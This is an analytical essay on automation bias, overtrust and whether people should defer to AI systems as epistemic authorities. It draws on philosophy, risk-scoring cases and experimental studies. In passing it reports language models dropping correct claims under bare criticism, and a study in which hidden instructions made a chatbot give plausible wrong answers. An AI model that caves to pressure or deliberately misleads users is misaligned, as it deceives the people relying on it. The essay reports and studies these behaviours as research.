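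Suppose a gauge goes into its red zone for ten seconds at unpredictable times, as the gauges in Skitka's simulator did. An operator who glances at it once a minute will catch about one event in six. To be sure of catching them all, he must look every ten seconds, which takes up a tenth of his attention if each look lasts a second. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the events occur, how much harm they do, and what else needs watching, so it can't be judged from his record of missed events.

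The ideal way to monitor a machine is difficult to work out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* scores how efficiently people divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the idea that people should check a reliable machine less often. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient with time, so the researchers doubted that complacency explained their poor performance. A different way of scoring attention could give a different ideal, and so a different assessment of the same people.

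*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) provides direct evidence that people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. The researchers varied how hard a task was, how easy the AI's explanations were to understand, and how much money people could earn by doing well. When the task was harder, people made more use of the explanations and over-relied on the AI less than people who saw only its predictions. Over-reliance increased when the explanations were harder to understand and decreased when a bonus was available. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice". This supports the view that people save effort and suggests that they take some account of the consequences, but it doesn't show that they save the right amount.

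People may also overlook harm to others when they decide whether to check a machine's output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that shallow review of AI-written code becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. But consequences can feel remote to a reviewer because they fall on somebody else. A radiologist who counts only his own inconvenience may skip a check that the possible harm to the patient would justify. The argument from the cost of checking excuses him only if c includes that harm.

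In some work, there is no reason to use a machine if a person has to check everything it produces. *The Checking Problem* (2026) contrasts extracting facts from documents, where checking an answer takes much less effort than producing it, with work that depends mainly on judgement, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. To properly verify an AI's estimate of tumour cells, a pathologist may have to make the estimate himself.

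Forming a quick opinion can help a person decide when a full check is worthwhile. In the 90% and 70% example, the chance that the machine is wrong is 10% before the person forms a view. It falls to about 5% if he agrees with the machine and rises to 21% if he disagrees. If the burden of a full check is 15% of the harm from a mistake, checking is worthwhile only after a disagreement. Someone who notices the conflict and goes with the machine may therefore be right to prefer its answer to his own but wrong not to look further.

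### Confidence and the loan officer

Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, especially when it performs much better than people on tasks they can't verify in a reasonable time. They object to deference by people who have weighed contrary evidence and judged, or could judge, the machine's output to be incorrect. This does not yet answer the sceptic, because when a person who is right 70% of the time weighs the evidence and judges the machine wrong, that judgement can be mistaken in 79% of cases.

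Their main reply is that the sceptic has misunderstood overtrust. Whether trust is calibrated depends only on what the system can do, not on a person's confidence in his own judgement. Low confidence may cause him to trust a machine too much, but it can't make that trust appropriate.

The reply is right about trust but does not settle when people should follow a machine. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time but thinks he is right only 70% of the time. He knows the machine is right 90% of the time, so his trust in it is perfectly calibrated. He follows it whenever they disagree, but it is right in only 32% of those cases. He relies on the machine too much because he underestimates his own accuracy, not because he overtrusts it. Jovchevski and colleagues diagnose overtrust from the results of people's decisions, so they would probably find it here, but better information about the machine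 would not help him.

Confidence can also be accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an approach in which people should match their confidence to their expected reliability, as if they were measuring instruments. If the doctor did this, he would keep his own answers. The sceptic can therefore accept that confidence is not part of trust in the machine and still hold that a decision to defer depends on both confidence and trust.

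Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that, even if confidence did matter to calibration, deferring because of low confidence could still be biased. They imagine a loan officer assessing a small-business owner whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. The officer judges the applicant "likely creditworthy" but rates his confidence at only two out of four. An AI scoring system then labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data under-represent people who work in the gig economy, but he defers to it because it has generally been accurate in his experience. Jovchevski and colleagues say that if his decision proves incorrect, it was biased, because he had good reason not to trust the system that much in this case.

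The officer's low confidence matters little in this example. Suppose that he is right 60% of the time about applicants like this one, and that he doesn't know about the gap in the data. If he believes that the system is right 90% of the time, he should think it has an 86% chance of being right when they disagree, and deferring to it is sensible. If he knows about the gap and ignores it, he makes a mistake however confident he is. He is then biased because he applies the system's general record to a case where he has reason to think it doesn't hold.

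The officer can know about the gap without knowing how unreliable the system is, though. If it is right only 55% of the time about gig workers, it has a 45% chance of being right in this disagreement, and he should keep his own view. If it is right 65% of the time, the chance is 55%, and deferring is still slightly better. The officer may have met few gig workers, so his judgement may be worse on them too. His confidence matters again here, because he has to compare his estimate of his own reliability with the system's.

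*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) offers a rule that fits the case better. By default, a person should defer to an AI system with a well-established advantage over him. He should withhold or reconsider that deference if the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved itself, if there are signs of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if he has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The loan officer has at least one of these grounds, regardless of how confident he is. The gap in the data suggests that the system has not proved itself on applicants like this one, and it may not have taken into account that the variation in income is legitimate.

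The loan officer example therefore shows that the sceptic defines strong automation bias too narrowly. A person can show this bias without being sure that the machine is wrong, if he knows of a reason not to rely on it in this case and relies on it as if he knew of none. But the example doesn't show that the pathologists were in the same position, since Rosbach and colleagues do not report that any of them knew which images their AI would misjudge.

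The officer's rationality also can't depend on whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. His reasoning is the same in either case, and if he turns the applicant down, nobody will find out whether the loan would have been repaid. He also doesn't have to choose between his first impression and the system's label. Lange's rule requires him only to withhold or reconsider his deference, which he could do by asking the applicant for another year of accounts.

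## What it means to give a machine epistemic authority

A loan officer can depend on machines in several ways. When he adds up an applicant's income on a calculator, he uses the machine as an instrument. When he sees a high-risk label from a scoring system and concludes that the loan is riskier than he thought, though perhaps still worth making, he treats the label as evidence. If he stops considering the applicant's accounts because the system has already rated the applicant, he gives the system epistemic authority over his own judgement. He might refuse the loan in either of the last two cases, so the refusal does not show whether he weighed his own reasons.

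*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instruments from authorities by whether people credit them with expertise or judgement. It calls calculators, maps and clocks "cognitive artifacts", which people trust for their design and calibration. A machine's prediction is closer to testimony. The paper's example is a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. Its owner learns how far to believe it by comparing the predictions with the actual times.

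The distinction is hard to maintain. Few people who work out a long sum on a calculator weigh the result against their own mental arithmetic. They drop their own answer, as they might for an authority, and Lack and colleagues themselves later write that many people grant epistemic authority to a calculator. What is left for the person to judge may matter more. The calculator's total is only one input to the loan decision, but the risk label nearly answers the question the officer has to decide.

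### Preemption

When an authority's judgment replaces a person's own reasons, philosophers call it preemption. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for practical authority, the authority to tell people what to do. In one example, two people who cannot settle a dispute take it to an arbitrator, who considers the reasons on both sides and decides. If the loser reconsidered those reasons to see whether he ought to comply, asking the arbitrator would have been pointless. He would also be counting the reasons twice, since the decision already reflects them. Raz concluded that the decision replaces those reasons and is not added to them.

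Raz thought that only legitimate authorities deserve this treatment. On his account, an authority is normally legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. This condition compares two policies, so an authority can be legitimate even if some of its directives are mistaken.

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied the same structure to belief. She argued that if an authority believes something, I have a reason to believe it that replaces my other reasons for and against it. I may treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself.

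The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Lange sets it out as follows: if a source reliably outperforms me, the best way for me to reach the truth is to adopt its verdicts, and combining its judgement with mine in any way risks making me less accurate. Lange calls the corresponding view of machines AI preemptionism.

The argument is sound if a person cannot tell which cases are exceptions. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%, but the doctor sometimes has information the machine lacked, and is then right 98% of the time. He overrules the machine whenever he thinks he has such information. He gains eight percentage points of accuracy when he is correct about this and loses 20 when he is mistaken, so overruling improves his accuracy only if he is correct about it more than about 71% of the time. If the missing information makes the machine right only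 half the time in those cases, the figure falls to about 29%. Whether people should still weigh their own reasons thus depends a lot on how well they recognise the cases where those reasons are better than the machine's.

### The total evidence view and the case against preemption

On the total evidence view, an authority's judgement is strong evidence that a person should weigh with everything else he knows. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who defends a view of this kind, objects that preemption leaves people unable to correct a bad authority. A follower who sets aside his own reasons whenever his leader speaks has none left for noticing that the leader is talking nonsense. If his community trained him to trust that leader, preemption keeps him in that community. Lackey prefers to think of experts as advisers whose testimony people can question and weigh. In a 2021 paper, she considered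 experts who exploit deference, such as a doctor who abuses patients while pretending to treat them.

Lange argues that this objection and two related ones become stronger when the authority is an AI system. One related objection is that authorities may not have considered every reason a non-expert has. Because an AI system's reasoning is opaque and its record good, users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. The other is that preemption takes away people's own grounds for a belief. A doctor who defers to a colleague can usually reconstruct some of the colleague's reasoning, but a system that returns only a diagnosis gives him nothing to replace the grounds he has given up.

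On Lackey's worry about corrupt communities, Lange observes that people can question a human expert who contradicts himself or departs from the standards of his field. He writes that AI systems show neither hesitation nor self-doubt, so their users have fewer signs that something is wrong. This seems true of a bare diagnosis on a screen, but it is less true of a system that displays a confidence score or marks the cells it has counted.

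Preemptionists can reply that their view still leaves people to judge whether a source is an authority. A person needs his own reasons to make that judgement, and reasons of the same kind can lead him to withdraw it. If a warning panel has reported three engine fires this month and all were false alarms, a pilot can stop treating it as an authority on fires without weighing the evidence for a fourth fire.

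Raz's distinction between great mistakes and clear ones provides another possible reply. Someone who adds up thirty whole numbers may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will know without redoing the sum. But if his total contains a fraction, anyone can see that it is wrong, however small the error. Raz took no position on whether an authority's clearly mistaken directives are binding. If they aren't, a pathologist could reject an AI's claim that 120% of the cells in an image are tumour cells without counting any. To reject an estimate of 30%, he would have to make his own estimate first.

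Constantin and Grundmann defend a revised form of preemption, which they explain as a case of source-sensitive defeat. When I learn that someone much more competent has judged the matter, I have reason to doubt my own handling of the evidence. My reasons depend on my competence, so they lose their force. They argue that this version does not require blind trust. It seems to suit some cases better than others. A student who has just learned to diagnose faults should doubt his reading of a complicated pattern, but a trained pilot has little reason to doubt his reading of a temperature gauge in the normal range.

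Lange's own proposal is closer to this revised preemption than its name suggests. He describes the machine's output as a contributory reason, which users integrate with their own reasons. But his rule makes deference the default, and if none of its four grounds for withholding deference applies, the user's own reasons have no further effect, much as on the preemption view. A preemptionist could accept the three grounds that concern the source, so the dispute is about the fourth, that the user has reasons the system plausibly did not take into account.

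The opacity that counts against preemption also makes Lange's rule hard to follow, because users often can't tell what an opaque system has considered. He suggests that a user can give the AI the missing reasons and ask for an updated assessment. This works only if the system responds to the reasons and not just to the user's displeasure. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) tested this kind of exchange by asking each of 14 language models a question, challenging its answer with stock phrases such as "That's completely false", and recording the reply.

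The models abandoned or replaced their original claim in about 17% of 32,340 responses, although the challenges contained criticism but no new facts. The rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for DeepSeek 7B, a much smaller model. Some of the abandoned claims may have been wrong, in which case dropping them was an improvement. But when a machine agrees with a user after he objects, it may only be repeating his opinion.

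The two views also differ on how sure a person should be. When a person who is right 70% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 90% of the time, both views may support following the machine. A strict preemptionist seems committed to being 90% sure of the machine's answer, because the person's own opinion no longer counts. On the total evidence view, his opinion still counts, and the disagreement formula lowers the figure to 79%. This leaves him with about twice as much doubt, which may justify a second test but does not justify overruling the machine.

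### Applying the two views to automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a radiologist whose decision-support system classifies a lung nodule as benign. He notices the nodule's irregular, spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked heavily, both of which are warning signs. He judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but he discharges the patient without follow-up because he thinks the system knows better. They call this strong automation bias.

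If preemption is right and the system is a genuine authority on lung nodules, the radiologist may have been right to set aside what he saw. The system has analysed the same edges and interprets them better than he does. He would have been right even if the nodule turned out to be malignant, because a policy of following the system leads to fewer mistakes than relying on his own judgement.

The patient's smoking is different if the system analyses only the scan. Raz's arbitrator could replace the parties' reasons because he had considered them, but this system has not considered the smoking, so preemption on Raz's model gives the radiologist no grounds for ignoring it. Zagzebski's version is broader. It replaces all of a person's other reasons for and against a belief, and so seems to tell the radiologist to ignore even the smoking. A preemptionist could reply that a doctor who keeps making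 exceptions may do worse overall, but that depends on how well doctors choose exceptions, which researchers can test.

On the total evidence view, the radiologist's mistake is to set the warning signs aside. Following the system isn't necessarily a mistake. Another radiologist might consider the edges and the smoking, conclude that the system's record still outweighs them, and discharge the patient too. He would give the edges less weight than the smoking, because the system has probably used the edges already. Both radiologists follow the machine while aware of contrary evidence, so an experiment could count both as cases of strong automation bias. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find out whether the contrary evidence affected them, for example by asking how sure they were or by making the warning signs gradually worse until they changed their minds.

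Jovchevski and colleagues in effect side with the total evidence view, since they want people to treat automated recommendations as "contributory inputs rather than binding directives". A preemptionist would not accept this as a neutral description of good practice. Epistemic deference, as they define it, also does not show that anything has gone wrong, since people defer in the same way to a good authority.

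On a simple preemption view, people who never look at the contrary evidence seem to have done nothing wrong. If a pilot should set the gauges aside once the panel has reported a fire, he gains nothing by reading them. The weak form of automation bias would then be an efficient way to use an authority. But the pilot needs some grounds for thinking that the panel is an authority, and those grounds go out of date if nobody ever compares its reports with the gauges. A preemptionist can consistently ask for occasional checks of the panel, perhaps by maintenance staff rather than pilots, but will find it harder to explain why this pilot should have checked this report.

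The total evidence view does not by itself imply that the pilot was wrong. It requires people to weigh all the evidence they have, and a pilot who has not read the gauges has only the panel's report. Lange's fourth condition has the same gap, because it applies to reasons that the user already holds. Someone who never looks for such reasons may never find grounds to withhold deference.

In a 1967 paper, the statistician I. J. Good showed that a rational person should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding, and should expect to do better if the evidence could change the decision. On the total evidence view, a gauge reading could change the pilot's decision, so he should look at it unless looking takes too much time or attention. For a strict preemptionist, the reading would not change the decision, so it has no value. Neglecting a gauge and overruling it are therefore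 connected, because a pilot has reason to read the gauge only if he is willing to act on it.

People can leave a machine's answer unchecked without treating the machine as an epistemic authority. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI-written search summaries click through to verify them, and suggest that people are treating the text as an epistemic authority. Some may be, but others may want only a rough answer and would abandon it immediately if they saw a source that contradicted it.

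### Whether a machine can be an authority

So far, the argument has assumed that a machine could be a genuine authority. Lange adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which a source is an authority for a person only if it is in a substantially better position than the person to reach some goal, such as true beliefs on a subject. The person must also correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help him reach that goal. Authority in this sense is relative to the person, so an average doctor can be an authority for a patient but not for a specialist. Trust alone isn't enough, so a poor diagnostic system isn't an authority even if people believe it is excellent and treat it as one.

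Jäger's definition does not explicitly require an authority to have beliefs, but what Lange calls belief-based accounts do, and they also require it to be able to communicate reasons for its judgements. Zagzebski's thesis is also about what the authority believes. A warning panel that lights up when a sensor gets hot does not, in any ordinary sense, believe that there is a fire, so on these accounts it could at best be a useful instrument.

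Rico Hauswald defends the opposite conclusion in his 2025 paper *Artificial Epistemic Authorities*. As Alnasser and colleagues summarise it, AI can be an epistemic authority in a functional sense, because the differences in knowledge, the opacity and the deference between people and AI resemble those between people and human authorities. Lange agrees, arguing that some systems outperform experts on narrow tasks and detect patterns that no person could find, and that experts' reasoning is often as opaque to lay people as a machine's is to its users.

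These resemblances don't all support the conclusion equally. Superior accuracy is a reason to believe a source, but opacity is not, and Lange later treats it as a reason for caution. People's deference to machines shows that machines have the social position of an authority, but people can also defer to unreliable sources such as fortune-tellers. Lange also argues that we should reject accounts of authority that require beliefs, because AI systems seem already to serve as authorities. Yet he concludes that few current systems easily meet his standards, which include sustained accuracy, continuing reliability checks and some means for users to detect when they should stop deferring. This weakens his argument, which relies on the intuition that AI systems already serve as authorities.

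Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine rejected the idea that a machine can be an epistemic authority in 2024. In their view, expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions. They allow that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of his own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. If so, a pathologist who abandons his own judgement to the AI is not deferring to an authority, because the hybrid's understanding came from him.

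Hauswald's opponents can accept that people should often believe what accurate machines indicate. Someone who thinks of an AI model as a sophisticated thermometer can still follow it in every disagreement if it is accurate enough. The dispute matters more for what people can expect from a source besides accuracy. A doctor who hears about a new symptom will recognise that it might change the diagnosis, but an image classifier has no way to receive the information. Lack and colleagues accept that a technology can have legitimate authority for a task if its users understand what it does and does not do. But their example is an AI summary of articles that the user must check against the originals. A preemptionist would hardly call that authority, because the originals still count fully as reasons for belief.

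### How authority passes to a machine

Whether or not machines can have genuine authority, people treat some of them as if they had it. Jovchevski and colleagues attribute this to both the arrangements around the machine and the psychology of the person using it. They start with the machine's reputation for objectivity. People often regard the outputs of formal procedures and data analysis as neutral and consistent, as the students in Dijkstra's study did with the reasoning of supposed expert systems. Consistency is an advantage, but a system can also be consistently biased, for example by always undervaluing the same kind of applicant.

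A record of success is a better reason to trust a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which people see that a system is reliable, rely on it more, and so increase its authority even where human judgement may still be needed. The loop can also distort the record. Suppose a system is wrong in ten of 200 cases and a doctor checks one case in ten. He will find one error on average. If he counts every unchecked case as a success, he will think the system is wrong 0.5% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. The less he checks, the better the system seems, at least until he sees the consequences of its errors.

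Published comparisons of AI with clinicians may be a poor basis for giving a machine authority. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had surpassed clinicians. The review found that very few of these studies had a design that could reliably support the claim. A hospital that bought a system because of such studies would be giving it authority without reliable evidence that it outperforms clinicians.

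Organisations can also make a machine's output the default. If a doctor has to write a long justification whenever he departs from the system's recommendation, and nothing when he follows it, disagreeing takes him more time and draws attention to him. Jovchevski and colleagues add that audits and performance reviews can have a similar effect. They expect people to go on disagreeing occasionally but to regard it as exceptional and risky. A person who departs from a reliable system ought to have reasons, so it is fair to ask for them, but the requirement is a problem when people who follow the system don't have to give any.

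American sentencing law has a requirement in the other direction. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, but required them to explain which other factors independently supported the sentence. In a separate opinion, the chief justice stressed that a judge may consider the score but may not rely on it. This position is close to the total evidence view, but it also forbids judges to let the score settle the matter.

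Such a rule is hard to enforce. The judge in the Loomis case mentioned the high score at sentencing but later claimed that he would have imposed the same sentence without it, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. A judge can nearly always find other factors that support a sentence, such as the seriousness of the crime or the defendant's record, so a list of them does not show whether he weighed the score alongside them or started from it and looked for support.

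A machine is most likely to become a genuine authority through its users' loss of skill. People who constantly follow a system get less practice at weighing evidence and detecting errors, and Jovchevski and colleagues expect them to lose confidence in their own judgement. On Jäger's relative definition, this can make a machine an authority even if the machine has not improved. A pathologist who is right 95% of the time has no general reason to defer to an AI that is right 90% of the time. If years of deferring reduce his accuracy to 75%, he then has one, and a preemptionist who looked only at the two current records would advise him to keep deferring.

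Lange presents the total evidence view as a remedy, arguing that people who must watch for reasons not to defer will stay engaged. But watching for exceptions is different from making diagnoses, and exceptions are rare with a very reliable system. A pathologist would probably need to keep judging some images without the AI, even if he would be more accurate on those images with it.

### Obedience without belief

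People can also follow a machine without giving it any authority over what they believe. If a hospital disciplines doctors who depart from its software, a doctor may comply to keep his job even though he thinks the software is wrong. On Raz's account, the threat gives him another reason to weigh against the others, rather than replacing his reasons as an arbitrator's decision would, so he can still know what he thinks about the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues separate such cases from automation bias.

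In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many favoured risk scores for their own protection without finding them especially reliable. The finding goes back to work that the criminologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat published in 2015, and Jovchevski and colleagues took it from later legal writing about COMPAS. They omit that, according to the same legal writing, many of the respondents also regarded the tools as an improvement on subjective human judgement.

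This makes the survey a poor example of obedience without belief. A judge may think that a score predicts reoffending rather badly but that his own intuition predicts it even worse. He then has a reason to defer, because an authority only needs to be in a better position than the person who defers to it. He may also be glad that nobody will blame him. The survey reports both motives, but it asked for opinions and did not examine individual decisions, so it does not show which motive would matter more if the score contradicted a judge's view of a particular defendant.

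Judges can also use a score without believing or obeying it. An article by Esthappan, summarised by the American Bar Foundation (2024), draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges selectively cited risk scores in pretrial detention hearings to make punitive decisions seem legitimate. A judge who cites a score only when it supports what he already wants to do still relies on his own judgement, but he also depends on other people's respect for the score, which he helps to maintain each time he cites it.

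Jovchevski and colleagues take their other example from Pozzi's *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023). American doctors and pharmacists use NarxCare, a system owned by Appriss (now Bamboo Health), to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. According to Pozzi, the inputs to such scores include how far patients travel to a doctor or pharmacy, how many specialists they have seen, how they pay for medicines and whether they have a history of sexual abuse. The algorithm is proprietary, and Pozzi reports that outsiders cannot validate its results.

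The company states that the scores should "aid, not replace" medical decisions. According to Pozzi, daily practice contradicts this, because physicians must take the scores into account. Jovchevski and colleagues, citing her work, report that a doctor who prescribes outside the system's recommendations risks being marked as an "overprescriber", which can damage his reputation and may lead to the loss of his licence.

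A patient with a high score might explain that she lives in the country, far from any pharmacy, and sees several specialists for a serious illness. Pozzi points out that both facts raise a patient's score, because the system treats them as signs of "doctor shopping", or visiting several doctors to obtain more drugs. Suppose the doctor believes the patient but refuses the prescription anyway, because he is afraid for his licence. His behaviour looks exactly like strong automation bias, since he has acted on the score despite understanding the evidence against it, but he has not deferred to the machine about whether she is likely to misuse the drug.

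Another doctor in the same clinic might refuse because he believes the score over the patient. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023), a commentary on Pozzi's argument, warns that automation bias can prompt physicians to give a score more credibility than a patient's testimony "without good epistemic reasons". NarxCare can therefore involve automation bias as well as institutional pressure. In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, a reply to Pozzi, Burns describes the prescriber as having to balance the patient's credibility against the score. That fairly describes what the total evidence view requires, but it leaves out the threat to the doctor's licence, which may determine what he prescribes however he weighs the two.

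Neither view of authority would support the second doctor. Outsiders cannot validate the score, so he has little basis for recognising it as an authority. Even if he had a good basis, the patient has given him an explanation that the system did not consider. He could weigh her explanation, perhaps by checking where she lives and calling her specialists, and still decide that the risk was too high.

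A researcher could tell the two doctors apart by asking each of them privately, before and after he sees the score, how likely he thinks the patient is to misuse the drug. The first doctor's estimate should hardly change, while the second's should rise sharply and stay high even if the researcher assures him that no one will hold the prescription against him.

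## Whether people generally rate machines above their own judgement

A doctor who believes a risk score over his patient's explanation gives the machine too much credit. According to the overtrust account, he is typical. This account can explain errors in cockpits, laboratories and hospitals only if people generally favour machines over their own judgement, or at least do so where automation bias occurs.

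Whether researchers find that people favour machines depends on what they compare the machine with. A pathologist may trust an AI model's estimate more than a colleague's but still trust his own most. Or he may trust the model more than himself and be right to, because it makes fewer mistakes. He overtrusts it only if he gives it more weight than its accuracy deserves. Many of the best-known experiments compare a machine with a human adviser, which does not test for overtrust.

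### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a news article on later research, people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. If this were generally true, machines would lose influence too easily.

A single error can justify a large loss of trust, although the paper's subtitle describes this avoidance as erroneous. Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time thinks an algorithm is equally likely to be right 90% or 60% of the time. He expects it to be right 75% of the time, so he prefers it to himself. If its first forecast is wrong, he should think it has only a one-in-five chance of being the 90% kind and expect it to be right 66% of the time, so he should go back to his own judgement. If it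 errs only after nine correct forecasts, he should still expect it to be right about 87% of the time, and abandoning it would be a mistake.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found instead that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two results may be compatible, since people can start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when one fails. But a preference for algorithmic advice doesn't show that people rate algorithms above themselves. Someone who gives a person's advice a weight of 0.2 and an algorithm's a weight of 0.4 prefers algorithmic advice but still relies mostly on his own estimate.

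The largest attempt to reconcile such findings is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues. It combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations, a fairly small amount, when they thought that AI was more capable at the task and that the task did not require attention to individual circumstances. If either condition was missing, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets among the tasks where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis among those where they resist it.

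This rules out a preference for machines on every task. It is weaker evidence about overtrust, because people who prefer AI where they think it more capable may be right about its capability. The preference for AI was also stronger in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour, so a favourable opinion of AI is a poor predictor of how people use its advice.

People resist AI in diagnosis, yet many of the clearest reports of automation bias come from diagnosis. The resistance comes mostly from patients, while the bias appears in clinicians who use the machine at work, such as radiologists who accept a wrong suggestion. Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, similarly find that algorithmic decisions go with lower ratings of fairness and trust across 53 studies of applicants and employees. Recruiters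 who use the same software might still trust it.

The adviser's apparent expertise matters as well. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a fake news article a human had written. The students relied more on advice from either ChatGPT or linguistic experts than on advice from other students, so they may simply have preferred whichever adviser seemed to know more. The trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran is harder to explain this way, because an AI label on the advice influenced players but an expert label did not.

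Preferences also change with the setting. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, and changing the context in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, at 0.55. They suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task as more objective. Neither measure makes the algorithm more accurate, so both could just as easily persuade people to trust an inaccurate one.

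The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that the size of automation bias itself varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. This is compatible with the overtrust account if the account claims only that certain conditions lead people to trust machines too much. Its defenders then have to specify those conditions and show that people in them are not just following a machine they have good reason to believe.

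### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. Their study tests for overtrust more directly than a comparison of advisers does, because it compares the weight people give a machine with the weight they should give it.

Suppose that a radiologist estimates the probability of a disease as p and an AI model estimates it as a. If the disease is as likely as not beforehand and their errors are independent, the radiologist should combine the two estimates like this, with w equal to 1:

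odds of disease = p / (1 − p) × (a / (1 − a))^w

A radiologist who ignores the AI has a w of 0, one who gives it too little weight has a w between 0 and 1, and one who overtrusts it has a w above 1. If he estimates a 30% chance of disease and the AI estimates 80%, the correct combination is about 63%, which corresponds to a w of 1. With a w of 0.5 he would arrive at 46% and might report a diseased patient as healthy. The correct w is lower than 1 if he and the AI tend to misread the same images, so a researcher has to measure how far their errors overlap before deciding that a radiologist gives the AI too little weight.

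People usually give their own judgement more weight than they give advice. *Advice taking in medical decision making*, a review, calls this egocentric advice discounting and describes it as one of the most consistent findings in research on advice. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment also favoured their own judgement, but only slightly.

People who discount an AI's advice can still be misled by its mistakes. Suppose the same radiologist estimates 30%, and the AI wrongly estimates 95%. With a w of 0.5, he arrives at about 65% and reports a disease that isn't there. A researcher would count this as automation bias, although he gave the AI's estimate only half the weight he should have. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions in the mammography study could also have given the AI too little weight. Commission errors are therefore no evidence that people generally overtrust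 machines, even when people had examined the evidence and seen that it pointed the other way.

People may discount advice less often outside the laboratory. Studies of advice usually ask people for their own estimate before showing them the advice, and people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to change it. A radiologist whose screen shows the AI's marks as soon as the image opens may never form an estimate of their own.

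### Chatbots that give wrong answers

A pilot can check a warning panel against his gauges, but someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no second source at hand. He then has to rely on his own memory or reasoning, or search for evidence against the answer. Experiments with chatbots set up to give wrong answers show how often people accept those answers, but the experiments differ in what participants could use to check them.

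*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), the Wharton working paper that Dolan reported on, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult an on-screen version of ChatGPT as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

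People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it were about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than those working alone.

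The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence. Some of the people who "followed" its wrong answers would have given the same answers alone, because these were common mistakes and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the 53% of wrong-answer puzzles on which people consulted it, it reduced their correct answers by about 27 per 100 consultations. This is still a lot, but it is about a third of the apparent rate of surrender.

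Participants could check the chatbot's answer by working out the puzzle themselves, without another source. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for an answer before they consulted the chatbot, so the study could not show anyone giving up a correct one. Their definition of surrender fits weak automation bias because it involves adopting an answer without checking it, but they inferred the lack of checking from the final answers. Someone who worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting answer and found that the chatbot agreed would give the same final answer as someone who copied it.

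Their third experiment gives better evidence that people were not checking. Half of the participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, these people rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They were also more accurate without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%), so they were probably thinking harder about every puzzle. But the feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, which would lower their trust in it. Because each person received both the money and the feedback or neither, the experiment can't separate the effect of more checking from the effect of less trust.

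People who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. This supports the overtrust account, although Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles. But not everyone seemed to favour the machine. In the second experiment, 170 of 485 people consulted the chatbot once or not at all, and the accuracy of its answers made no significant difference to their own.

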